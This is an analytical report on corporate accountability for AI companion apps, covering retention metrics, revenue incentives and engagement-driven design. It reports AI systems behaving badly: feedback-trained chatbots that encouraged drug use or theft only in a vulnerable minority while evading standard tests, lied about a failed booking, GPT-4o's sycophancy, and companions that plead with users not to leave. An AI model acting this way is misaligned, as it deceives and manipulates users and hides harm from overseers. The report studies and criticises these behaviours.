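# Company accountability for the psychological effects of AI companions: retention metrics, user agency and human connection

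## What AI companions are and what it means for a company to be accountable

An AI companion is a chatbot sold or used for friendship, romance or emotional support. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to write plausible replies. The company that offers the companion decides whether it has a face and a voice, what it remembers about the user, how affectionate it is, and what it does when the user wants to leave.

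AI companions first became popular during the coronavirus pandemic. Replika, one of the oldest, gained half a million downloads in April 2020 alone, according to Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) in *Playing Games with My Heart*, an evaluation of five companion apps. *Playing Games with My Heart* also reports that there were 16 active companion apps in 2022 and 337 in July 2025.

### Apps, platforms and assistants

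In a single-companion app, the user makes one character and keeps it. Replika is the standard example, with more than 40 million reported users in 2025, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026). New users answer a long questionnaire about their wishes and their mental health, then see the companion as an animated figure in a room they can decorate. The companion also has a diary, and Rauh and colleagues observe that the diary and the memory features strengthen the illusion that the character stays active while the app is closed. Nomi, a smaller rival, also centres on a one-to-one relationship, though subscribers can create further characters. It has no games or levels, but it offers voice calls, generated pictures and group chats with several characters.

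A character platform offers users many characters to choose from. Character.AI, the best known, lets users chat with AI versions of their favourite characters. On such platforms, many of the characters are written by other users. Someone may talk to dozens of characters and grow attached to one or none of them.

Companies sell general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for writing, programming, looking things up and much else, but some people also use them for company. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that, among surveyed Americans who use AI for social or emotional purposes, 19% had named their chatbot and 28% had told it how to treat them.

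These product types overlap in use. *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) reports interviews with 20 long-term users, who between them used Replika, Nomi, Character.AI, ChatGPT, Claude and others as romantic partners, friends, creative collaborators or sources of emotional support. The types still matter for accountability because the sellers have promised different things. Replika's app-store description offers a "romantic partner or mentor", so its maker can hardly deny that it meant to design a relationship. The maker of an assistant can argue that it sold a tool and that users came to treat it as a friend. The strength of that argument depends on how the assistant behaves and what the company knew about its use.

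### How many people use them

Survey estimates of how many people use AI for companionship vary widely, mainly because the survey questions differ. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) surveyed a census-matched sample of 2,028 UK adults before enrolling them in a month-long trial. Over the previous twelve months, 33% had used AI for company, social contact or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. Of those who had, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant and only 5% a product designed for companionship. Because participants had agreed to spend a month talking to a chatbot, the sample may overrepresent people who were already comfortable with the idea.

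Enock and Margetts (2026), in *Large Language Models in the UK*, asked 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 whether they had ever used an AI companion, such as Replika or Character.AI. About a fifth (20.2%) said yes, though nearly a third of those had used one only once or twice. Among people who used any chatbot at least weekly, 31% used it for personal and emotional support. Both figures are probably too high for the country as a whole, because the sample came from an online panel in which 92.7% had used a chatbot. A 2026 Ipsos study for the BBC, cited by Enock and Margetts, put that share at 58% of the UK public.

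The Imagining the Digital Future Center used the broadest definition to reach its American figure of 27% of adult internet users. It counted anyone who had used a chatbot in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, the most common of which was entertainment, at 66%. One in five had turned to a chatbot when lonely, and 9% had used one for romantic chat. As in the British surveys, general-purpose chatbots were more widely used than companion apps, with 83% of these users having used ChatGPT and 8% Character.AI. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) finds the same pattern among 467 British and American adults who used AI socially. Three quarters named a general-purpose model as their companion, and about a fifth named a dedicated app. They spent an average of about five and a half hours a week with it, but the time varied so widely that the average describes few of them.

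Use among the young is at least as common. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media, describes a Gallup survey of about 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Nearly half of the Australians with an AI friend rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with only 12% of the Poles, so "companion" evidently covers relationships of very different importance. A 2025 survey cited by Rauh and colleagues found that 72% of Americans aged 13 to 17 had tried an AI companion, 52% used one regularly, and 33% used one for social interaction and relationships.

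The evidence suggests that between a fifth and a third of adults in Britain and the United States have used a chatbot in this way, that far fewer do so daily, and that most of this use is on products not marketed as companions. An accountability scheme that covered only the dedicated apps would therefore miss most users, though perhaps not the most attached ones.

### How the products earn money

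Dedicated apps make money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, often in combination. Rauh and colleagues bought a subscription and in-app currency to see the features behind the paywall. In HiWaifu, an anime character app and one of the five apps they studied, a full-screen video advertisement played each time they opened a chat. Linky, another of the five, has daily tasks and slot-machine games.

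Companies have mostly funded general-purpose assistants through subscriptions, but they are now adding advertising. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) cites Microsoft, which has built advertising formats for its Copilot assistant, and Meta, which uses people's conversations with its AI to personalise the advertisements they see. A company that offers both free and paid plans has the challenge of earning enough from advertising to fund the service while still giving people reasons to pay for a better tier.

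Every reply from an AI companion uses computing power that the company must pay for, and these costs can put it in serious financial trouble. On 12 October 2026, Character.AI filed for Chapter 11, the American bankruptcy procedure under which a firm can keep operating while a court supervises its debts. A buyer has until 17 December to come forward. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales*, reports that the company's advertising revenue had grown fivefold in 13 months, from $0.5 million to $2.5 million a month, and that computing made up 45% of its costs. The platform was heavily used, but few users paid for it. 杨 (2026), in *Character.AI破产启示录*, written for the Chinese site DoNews, puts its audience at over 20 million people a month, who spent an average of 75 minutes a day on it. About 139,000 of them, less than 0.7%, paid for a subscription.

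Time spent with a companion does not in itself earn the company money. If subscribers pay a flat monthly fee, one who stays for years and writes little is worth more than one who talks all night, because each reply costs the company money. Advertising reverses the incentive, because each further minute is profitable as long as the advertisements bring in more than the replies cost. A company's source of income will therefore affect what sort of attachment it has reason to encourage.

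### How a chatbot learns from people's ratings

Part of a companion's manner comes from written instructions, a few paragraphs that tell the model to be, say, playful or devoted. The rest comes from training. A language model first learns to predict text. At that stage it can continue a passage but makes a poor conversation partner. Developers then refine it with techniques commonly called "post-training" (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

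Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a widespread technique that uses people's ratings to train chatbots. Raters read two replies to the same message and mark the one they prefer. Suppose the message comes from someone who has quarrelled with their sister and means to cut her off. One reply takes the user's side, and the other asks how the sister might tell the story. A second program learns from many thousands of such choices to predict which reply a rater would prefer, then scores the chatbot's replies. Training gradually adjusts the chatbot towards replies that score well. If raters mostly preferred replies that took the user's side, the chatbot will side with all users more often, even though nobody wrote a rule telling it to.

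The rater sees a single exchange and cannot know how a hundred such replies would affect the two sisters. Kirk and colleagues are concerned about this gap because developers typically train models to gain approval in brief, isolated interactions, and people then use them for months. This way of training also makes it harder to establish who did what. No employee chose the reply a given user received, but the company chose the raters, the question they answered and the score to optimize in training. Where a companion app runs on another developer's model, the two companies made those choices between them.

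### What accountability means

People often use "accountability" as a general term of praise for decent and open conduct. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens argued that the word is nearly useless for analysis in this broad sense. He defined it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

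The forum must be a definite person or body, such as a court, an inspectorate or a parliament, so a statement to the world at large does not count. The actor must be under a formal or informal obligation to give an account, and cannot simply choose which account to give. Consequences need only be possible. They may include fines, damages or bad publicity, and someone other than the forum may impose them. Many ombudsmen, for example, cannot punish anybody but often secure redress. Accountability also concerns past conduct, although an actor that expects questions will often change its conduct beforehand. For example, a companion company would have a reason to find out how many of its users had withdrawn from their friends if it knew a regulator would ask.

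Bovens had public bodies in mind, particularly the European Union, but his scheme applies fairly well to companies. It even helps with the problem, just described, of many people each contributing a little to a result that none of them chose, which Bovens calls "the problem of many hands". One remedy he describes is to treat the organisation itself as the actor, so that the forum need not work out which employee did what. But the reason for the obligation does not carry over. Officials owe an explanation because they use power that voters and parliaments have delegated to them. A private company has no such mandate, so its duty to explain has to come from a contract, a statute or some further argument.

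Companion companies already answer to investors, who can question a founder about growth, judge the answer and withhold the next round of funding. This meets every part of the definition of accountability. Character.AI now also has to account for its finances to a bankruptcy court in Delaware. Bovens asks which aspect of conduct an accountability arrangement covers, and both of these cover money. Holding a company accountable for whether its product left users lonelier or less able to make up their own minds requires a forum with the standing and information to ask about those effects.

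Three related ideas are easy to confuse with accountability. The first, moral responsibility, concerns who deserves praise or blame, and it doesn't require a forum. A designer who writes a message in which a companion begs a lonely user to stay may be to blame for what follows, even if nobody outside the company learns who wrote it.

Legal liability is exposure to a court's order, usually an order to pay. It overlaps with accountability, since Bovens counts courts among the forums, but a company can face one without the other. A companion company that settles a family's claim before trial may pay a great deal without explaining its conduct. A regulator might also question the company in public and condemn its design without requiring any payment.

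Transparency means making information available. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, has published an estimate that 2.9% of conversations with Claude are "affective", a category that includes emotional support and companionship. A forum would struggle to do its job without such figures. But publishing the estimate did not oblige Anthropic to defend it or to say what the company does differently because of it.

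This report examines the claim that companies selling AI companions design relationships, and should therefore be accountable for how those relationships affect users' judgement and ties with other people. A company is accountable in this sense if an outside body can demand an explanation of those effects, judge the explanation and impose consequences based on it.

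## What retention metrics measure and what they reward

Companies that make AI companions already measure their users closely. They mostly record how much people use the product and how long they keep paying for it, and they use these figures to help decide which version of a companion to release to everyone. If a regulator asked about users' loneliness or judgement, a company might have no data to provide because it may never have measured them.

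### What the metrics count

| Metric | How a company calculates it |
|---|---|
| Mean session length | total minutes (or messages) ÷ number of sessions |
| Daily active users | number of different people who use the product on a given day |
| Monthly active users | number of different people who use it in a given month |
| 30-day retention | new users who come back on day 30 ÷ all new users who started together |
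| Monthly churn | subscribers who leave during the month ÷ subscribers at its start |
| Lifetime value | monthly profit per subscriber ÷ monthly churn |

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) measures session length as the average number of messages users send per conversation. The paper comes from Chai, an app whose chatbots act as friends, mentors or fictional characters.

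Counts of active users don't measure time spent, so someone who sends a single message counts the same as someone who talks for six hours. Companies often divide the number of daily active users by the number of monthly active users. A result of 20% means the average monthly user is active on about six days in thirty.

Companies measure retention by following one group of new users over time. Irvine and colleagues say that commercial firms often aim to optimise retention, but that it is slow and expensive to measure because a company must keep the same people on the same chatbot for a month. Session length is available within hours, so developers have a practical reason to optimise for it even when they want to improve retention.

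Lifetime value is the total profit a company expects from an average subscriber, and it depends on churn, the share of subscribers who leave each month. If churn is a fixed share *c*, everyone pays for the first month, a share 1 − *c* pays for the second, (1 − *c*)² for the third, and so on. These shares add up to 1/*c*, the average number of months a subscriber pays. With churn at 10%, the average is ten months, so a profit of $10 a month gives a lifetime value of $100. If churn falls to 8%, lifetime value rises to $125, even if the company finds no new customers and doesn't raise its price.

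### An invented example

Suppose a company runs an A/B test, a randomised trial of two versions of a product, on its AI companion, with 10,000 new users in each group. When a user says goodnight, version A says goodnight back. Version B says it had hoped to hear more about the user's day, and writes the next morning to ask why they left so soon. The numbers here are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
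|---|---|---|
| New users | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Still using it on day 30 | 2,000 (20%) | 2,400 (24%) |
| Of these, wish they used it less | 300 (15%) | 720 (30%) |
| Of these, content with their use | 1,700 | 1,680 |
| Monthly churn among subscribers | 10% | 8% |
| Lifetime value at $10 a month | $100 | $125 |

Version B does better than Version A on retention, churn and lifetime value, and a gap of four percentage points in retention is far too large to be chance in groups of this size. But B has 400 more users on day 30 and 420 more who wish they used it less, so the number of contented users is almost the same. The company would learn this only by asking users. Wishing to use something less is weak evidence of harm, since many people say the same of television, but it is a reason to doubt that the extra 400 came back because the companion was good for them.

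### When engagement and benefit part

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) formally model how a company that runs a feed of posts and videos can fail to make its users happy, even though it sincerely wants to, because it infers what they want from what they do. They compare the company to a party host who sees guests empty a bowl of crisps and refills it, when some of them were hoping the host would take it away.

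The user in the model has two selves. The considered self wants a certain amount of content and would then rather do something else. The impulsive self takes the next item whenever it appeals. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the considered self's preferences as what the user really wants. Four quantities determine what happens:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the considered self.
- *W* is what the user would have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
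- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the considered self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user carries on regardless. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. While the user still wants to be there, they consume 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net benefit of *v* − *W*. Once they have had enough, impulse carries them through another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. Each of these costs them *W*, because they get nothing from it and give up something else. Adding the two phases gives:

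expected benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

If the expected benefit would be negative, the considered self does not open the app at all, and the session length is zero.

Raising *p* lengthens the session and lowers the benefit. With *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, chosen here for easy arithmetic, the results are:

| Moreishness (*p*) | Session length | Benefit to the user |
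|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 (the user quits) | 0 |

A company that tracked only session length would raise *p* to 0.8, where the user gains nothing. Raising it further would make the user leave, with no warning in the earlier data. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest sessions leaves the user with zero benefit.

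Other things often vary too. If a change makes replies more valuable but also makes users want more of them, benefit and session length rise together up to a point and then diverge. They rise together throughout if the change raises only *v* and *q*. The company cannot distinguish these cases using session lengths alone.

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that when the content that maximises engagement differs from the content that maximises benefit, the more engaging content is either more moreish or holds the user's interest for longer while giving less value per item. The second case can occur even when the user isn't acting on impulse. For example, a companion might take twenty messages to help someone word an apology when three would have been enough.

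Engagement is a good guide to users' benefit when no content is very moreish and all content has roughly equal value. Suppose moreishness, *p*, never exceeds α, and value, *v*, always lies within β of some typical value *v₀*. If a company then maximises engagement, the user loses at most 2β*T* + α(*v₀* + β)/(1 − α), where *T* is the session length under the content that is best for the user. With α and β both at 0.1, *v₀* = 3 and *T* = 2, the user loses at most about 0.75, out of a possible benefit of roughly 4. If α is 0.5 instead, the limit rises to 3.5, which guarantees the user almost no benefit. This case for trusting engagement depends on the product meeting both conditions, which engagement data cannot establish.

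In the model, session length is a worse guide than retention to whether users benefit. The considered self decides whether to open the app, so a user who keeps coming back must expect to gain from it. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that companies track how many people choose to visit, since long sessions combined with fewer visitors point to moreish content. The basic model does not account for the higher retention of Version B in the invented example. One possible explanation is contact that the user did not seek. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that when people encounter a platform's videos inside other apps, the considered self has no chance to decline the visit. Companions that message users first work in a similar way, and Meta has trained chatbots to do this.

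### How a metric becomes behaviour

The simplest way for a metric to shape a companion is through repeated A/B testing. Engineers make several versions that differ in their instructions or training. The company gives each version to a random group of users, compares the groups on chosen metrics such as retention, releases the version that does best and builds the next candidates from it. Because users were assigned at random, the company can be confident that the winning version caused the higher retention, even if it doesn't know why. If users came back because that version flattered them, the flattery carries over into the next candidates.

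A single test has little influence because it chooses between a few candidates, but the influence builds up when a company tests constantly, as OpenAI does. According to OpenAI's job advertisement *Product Manager, Statsig*, teams across ChatGPT rely on an in-house system called Statsig to measure the effects of new features and make product decisions.

Developers can also use the metric to choose each reply. Chai did this in an experiment that Irvine and colleagues reported in 2023. The company started with GPT-J, an open model that is small by present standards, and trained it further on novels because ordinary conversation data had made it dull. It then trained a reward model, a program that scores replies, on records of its users' chats instead of paid raters' choices. One version counted a reply as good if the user kept talking and bad if the user then stopped. Another counted a reply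 as bad if the user pressed the button asking for a different one. For each user message, the chatbot drafted four replies and showed the one with the highest score.

Chai compared three reward models with the plain chatbot over 30 days, giving each a separate group of new users:

| The reward model favoured replies after which the user ... | Change in conversation length | Change in 30-day retention |
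|---|---|---|
| kept talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| did not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| did both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The retention figures have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They are also relative, and Irvine and colleagues do not give the underlying rates, so a 30% rise could mean that 13 users in 100 stayed instead of 10.

The experiment shows that a small company could raise retention considerably using only its own chat logs. It also shows that session length and retention can respond quite differently. Rewarding replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Avoiding replies that users disliked raised retention by twice as much. Chai did not measure how users felt afterwards, and the paper does not describe the winning replies, so the results cannot show whether the chatbot became more manipulative or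 merely less boring. The paper is also rough, with some figures still marked "X".

Training on users' ratings goes further, because it changes the chatbot itself. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. The chatbot talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave a thumbs up or a thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the conversations that users liked and away from those they disliked, then ran another round.

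In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they were tempted by drugs, violence or theft, and rated it highly when it encouraged them. Within a few rounds of training, it reliably gave that encouragement. In another setting, users could not see that a booking tool had failed, and the chatbot learned to tell them that the booking had gone through.

A chatbot predictably learns to encourage drug use if every user rewards it for doing so. Williams and colleagues therefore simulated therapy users who mostly did not reward harmful encouragement. When only 2% did, the chatbot learned to identify those users from details of their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else proper advice. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language were no worse than before training.

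The remedies worked poorly. Adding safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, but it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead.

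The users in this experiment were simulated, and nobody knows what share of real users would reward a chatbot for harmful encouragement. But the experiment shows that training a chatbot on user approval can produce harm confined to a small group. A company that looked only at averages would see satisfaction rise and miss that harm.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Five months after Williams and colleagues published their results, OpenAI had a related problem with ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. On 25 April 2025, it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the default model for most of them. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

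OpenAI had used user approval at two stages. During training, it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before release, it ran A/B tests measuring ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the users in the test seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought that it felt slightly off, but the release process had no test for sycophancy that might have settled the matter, and the company went with the users' response. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

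OpenAI's account is vague about the "patterns of use". *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that by April 2025 the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important yardstick for the team behind ChatGPT. Of the many candidate updates engineers had produced, one known as HH stood out in testing. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it each day. OpenAI released HH even though the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had warned that it went too far in keeping conversations going and validating the user.

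This is the best-documented case of a company choosing a more sycophantic chatbot partly because more people came back to it. It is weaker evidence that sycophancy keeps people in the long run, because the test was short and ChatGPT's most vocal users complained as soon as the update reached everyone. A company that cared only about its reputation might have withdrawn the update just as fast. But OpenAI went back to its March version, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged was also too sycophantic. That version drew no comparable outcry and remained the default.

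OpenAI has since said it will block a release over personality or honesty problems even when A/B tests look good. That commitment soon came under commercial pressure. In August 2025 the company replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back more against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users and declared a "Code Orange". One goal in the accompanying memo was to raise daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

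The users most attached to GPT-4o barely affect a figure like that. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still chose it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. If all of them had left ChatGPT, daily use would have fallen by a fiftieth of the growth the memo had asked for. Harm to these users could be just as hard to see in the average.

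### What companies say they optimise

Since the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI has publicly rejected time spent in ChatGPT as a goal. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the company cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign of success. It also says OpenAI tracks whether users return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

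Judging an assistant by return visits rather than time spent is sensible when people use it to draft letters. Someone who finishes in five minutes and returns the next day has probably been well served. The distinction is less helpful when people use ChatGPT for company, because a lonely person who checks in briefly every morning and evening scores well on OpenAI's preferred measure whether the habit helps or harms them. The October target for daily users was consistent with the August statement, in which OpenAI dropped time spent as a measure but kept return visits.

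In July 2023 Replika's founder, Eugenia Kuyda, said that because the company sold subscriptions, it did not try to maximise engagement. She also said it monitored whether users reported feeling happier or less lonely (Kahn, 2023, *Stigma of dating a chatbot will fade, Replika CEO predicts*). That November another executive said the company had to be "vigilant about not optimizing for engagement" (Axios, 2023, *Replika exec*).

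A flat monthly fee removes a company's reason to prolong each conversation, but the company still has a strong reason to keep users attached enough not to cancel. The formula for customer lifetime value shows how much keeping them is worth.

In a late 2024 interview on the podcast Pioneers of AI, *Replika is building your next friend*, Kuyda argued that a companion built around engagement could go in "a pretty bad direction", and that relationships which occupy someone all day are usually unhealthy. She proposed that companies instead give the AI a "human flourishing metric" covering purpose, close relationships, health and financial stability. She thought measuring happiness alone was not enough, because a grieving person can be unhappy and still be flourishing. She also wanted companies to state openly what their companions were built to achieve, and hoped that users would eventually pay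 Replika whatever they thought its help had been worth.

Replika does not appear to have published such a metric. Kuyda stepped down as chief executive in early 2025 but stayed on as an adviser. When asked in October 2025 about the risk of isolation, she said "we're measuring the effects" and working with researchers, according to Rödder (2026), in *AI Can’t Replace a Therapist, But Millions Use It Like One*. In May 2026, her successor, Klochko (2026), presented flourishing as the "single goal" of the biggest update in Replika's history in *AI isn’t the problem, it just forgot real life*. He promises a companion that nudges users to contact the people in their lives and cites academic studies of Replika users, but gives no measure for judging whether the update worked. Occasional outside studies can't replace a metric that helps the company choose between versions.

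Replika's job advertisement *Growth Product Manager* tells applicants, "Your job is one number", which is the predicted revenue from every user who installs the app or arrives through its website. The successful applicant may raise that number by improving retention, but the advertisement expects most of the gains to come from pricing and paywalls. Another advertisement, *Product Marketing Manager (Web Funnels)*, asks for A/B tests of prices and payment screens to raise predicted lifetime value. An older version of *Growth Product Manager* set a target of at least 10% growth in new revenue every month, which would more than triple it in a year.

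Any subscription business employs people to raise revenue, so these advertisements don't show that Replika trains its companion on revenue or uses revenue to choose its personality. Replika may also measure well-being internally. But outsiders can find a precise commercial target and only a general statement about flourishing, so they can't check which one the company puts first when the two conflict.

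### Whether coming back is evidence of value

Companies have a reasonable defence of retention. People are busy and can delete an app in seconds, so if they return after a month, and particularly if they pay, the most likely explanation is that they get something from it. Retention is also harder to inflate than minutes of use. Chai's results give this view some support, since the reward model for avoiding replies users disliked improved retention more than the one for prolonging conversations. The model of Kleinberg and colleagues also supports it, because in that model users decide on reflection whether to return. And a company that overrode its users' choices for the sake of their flourishing would be claiming to know better than they do how they should live.

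Much of this is persuasive. Low retention is good evidence that a companion is not helping people, and a company would be foolish to ignore it. But it doesn't follow that a companion with high retention is helping them.

Companies can influence whether users return. Morning messages, companions that reproach users for saying goodbye, and the prospect of losing a companion that remembers years of conversation all make leaving harder without making the companion any better. A user's return is a free choice only to the extent that the company hasn't influenced the decision.

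Another difficulty is that Kleinberg and colleagues assume a fixed value for *W*, what the user could be doing instead, and treat users as unchanging, a simplification they acknowledge. For an AI companion, *W* includes time with friends, and friendships weaken when people neglect them. The user in the earlier table with a *p* of 0.8 had an expected benefit of zero and was on the verge of quitting. Suppose this user loses some friends because they spend months of evenings with the companion, and *W* drops from 1 to 0.5. The same formula then gives an expected benefit of 3, so they will stay. Staying is the right choice given their life as it now is, but the companion has not improved and they are worse off than before they started using it.

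Many people have few alternatives to an AI companion for reasons unrelated to it, such as bereavement, illness or a move to a new town. They may gain a great deal from a companion, and a rule that treated their continued use as a sign of harm would serve them badly. Measuring how often companions weaken people's other relationships requires experiments. Retention figures are not enough, because a widower with few visitors and a student who has stopped replying to her friends can have the same record of daily use.

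## How companies design relationships, and when design becomes manipulation

Holding a company accountable for what brings users back requires showing that it designed the relationship, and "designed" can mean at least three things.

A company most plainly designs a relationship when it chooses a feature for its effect on the bond. Paradot, one of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues evaluated, awards "relationship points" for certain actions, and the points seem to have no other purpose. A company may also add a feature for another reason while being able to foresee its effect on the bond. Memory saves users from repeating themselves, but its developers can predict that people will grow fonder of something that remembers their mother's name. Finally, a company may keep a behaviour that nobody there planned but that training or A/B testing produced. GPT-4o's flattery seems to have arisen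 this way.

Each sense calls for different evidence. Showing that a company chose an effect requires internal documents, or a feature with no other plausible purpose. Foresight depends on what a competent developer knew at the time. If a company merely kept a behaviour, what matters is when it learned of the effect or should have checked for it. A published audit can therefore change what a company has to answer for, even if the product stays the same.

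### The levers

The most basic way companies design a relationship is to give the user a persona to relate to. They supply a name, a face, a manner and often a backstory, or offer a menu of personas. Paradot's characters have a job and a home city. Linky's menu includes a category called "Yandere", for possessive and sometimes violent lovers.

An app with memory stores facts from earlier conversations and supplies them to the model when they seem relevant, so a companion that asks how an interview went seems to have been wondering about it. Memory also makes the app harder to leave, because the shared history usually stays with the company. *Companion AI and Ethical Design* (2026) counts 866 records in Replika's Reddit community about lost continuity, and describes users' grief when an update in December 2020 wiped their companions' stored memories.

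Unprompted messages reach people who have not decided to open the app. Linky sent Rauh and colleagues dozens of notifications a day, most of them suggestive, and turning them off required finding at least four settings on two screens. Linky and Paradot also give users in-app currency for switching notifications on.

Replika, Linky and Paradot borrow levels and rewards from video games. They reward the first visit of each day and track the relationship by level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". These rewards give users a reason to return on days when they have nothing to say.

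Simulated need appeals to users' kindness. When a companion sends messages expressing loneliness, worry about the user's absence or fear of deletion, users may respond as they would to a person in distress and feel that leaving would be cruel.

Companies that paywall intimacy let users form an attachment for free, then charge for the next step in the relationship. *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) reports that a Replika subscription, then $19.99 a month, let users choose whether the companion was a friend, partner, spouse, sibling or mentor. When a member of Rauh's team tried to read the memories Paradot said it was creating, the app showed a sales pitch. Replika's subscription page shows the companion standing in the background.

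### What the audit of five apps found

Rauh and colleagues looked for such features systematically in November 2025. From more than 130 apps, they picked the five most used that explicitly simulate relationships and let users customise a character. One researcher followed a script on a factory-reset phone in three stages: signing up, exploring the free version, and buying then cancelling a subscription. The script included breaks of 4 and 25 hours to see what the app would send. For the second and third stages, two researchers marked up each recording independently, then compared notes.

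The researchers recorded 276 dark patterns. In 87, information was missing, late, unclear or misleading, such as a claim that a character had "infinite" memory. Another 100 involved the way an app presented choices, typically with a large button to subscribe and a tiny cross to decline. The remaining 89, including many pop-up advertisements, fitted neither group. The researchers also marked 171 instances of anthropomorphism, where the app presented the character as human, for instance as having feelings or a past.

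| App | Information dark patterns | Choice dark patterns | Anthropomorphism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 51 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 58 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 25 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 19 |
| Linky | 14 | 20 | 18 |

A higher count does not mean an app is more harmful. Researchers have more to mark in an app with more screens, and a short visit by a new user cannot show what happens after a year. Many of the dark patterns concern payment and would be familiar from other kinds of apps. Trained annotators disagreed about 12% of the patterns that fitted neither main group, often over whether something was a dark pattern or ordinary marketing.

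The anthropomorphism figures are more informative about design. Of the 171 instances, 84 were in text or images that a model generated, and the company may not have anticipated any particular one. But 67 were in the interface, which people at the company built and approved. Replika's diary, for example, is a feature the company chose to include.

The researcher also told each companion that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's companion replied, in part, "Wait, please don't go!" and said it would miss the user deeply. Replika's asked why. HiWaifu's expressed some hurt and walked away, while Paradot's sent only a picture of a blank-faced character. Because the test used one message per app, it shows what the apps can produce but not how often.

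### Endings and simulated need

Companies also shape relationships by what they leave out. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025), in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, describe 18 potentially harmful traits, four of them in detail. For each of the four, they propose causes such as commercial incentives and effects such as reduced autonomy. The work is conceptual, and they present these causal links as hypotheses for others to test.

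By their definition, a companion harms someone if that person is worse off overall than they would have been either without it or with a more responsibly designed one. The second comparison is useful for judging companies because it tests their design decisions without requiring a view on whether AI companions should exist. It is also demanding, since a companion could improve a lonely man's life and still count as harming him if a feasible redesign would have spared him serious distress.

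Relationships with AI companions have no natural endpoint. Human relationships end or loosen when people die, move away or quarrel, but an AI companion lasts as long as the company runs it, so the user has to end the relationship. Knox and colleagues quote a Replika user who realised that the companion depended on their attention and could find no way to provide for it after their own death. The user had not spoken to it for about a day, since having that thought.

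Knox and colleagues suggest companions that become more independent over time, or that reach the end of a story. They cite the Tamagotchi, a pocket-sized digital pet of the 1990s. Children were upset when a neglected one died, but some well-raised ones found a partner and left home. No companion platform has built in a deliberate ending, according to *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026). Companies have a financial reason not to, and users who are content with a companion are unlikely to want the company to end the relationship. There is a stronger case for demanding that companies make leaving easy for users who want to leave.

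De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, uses attachment theory to explain why a companion's simulated need is powerful. Attachment theory is the psychological study of how people seek safety in others. Distressed people look for comfort from someone they trust, while a separate set of motives prompts people to comfort others who seem distressed. A companion that comforts users and also pleads with them draws on both. Leaving then means losing a source of comfort and abandoning someone who appears to need help. De Freitas calls this "caregiving-system capture" and suggests that it could lead users to neglect friends because they are directing their care to the companion.

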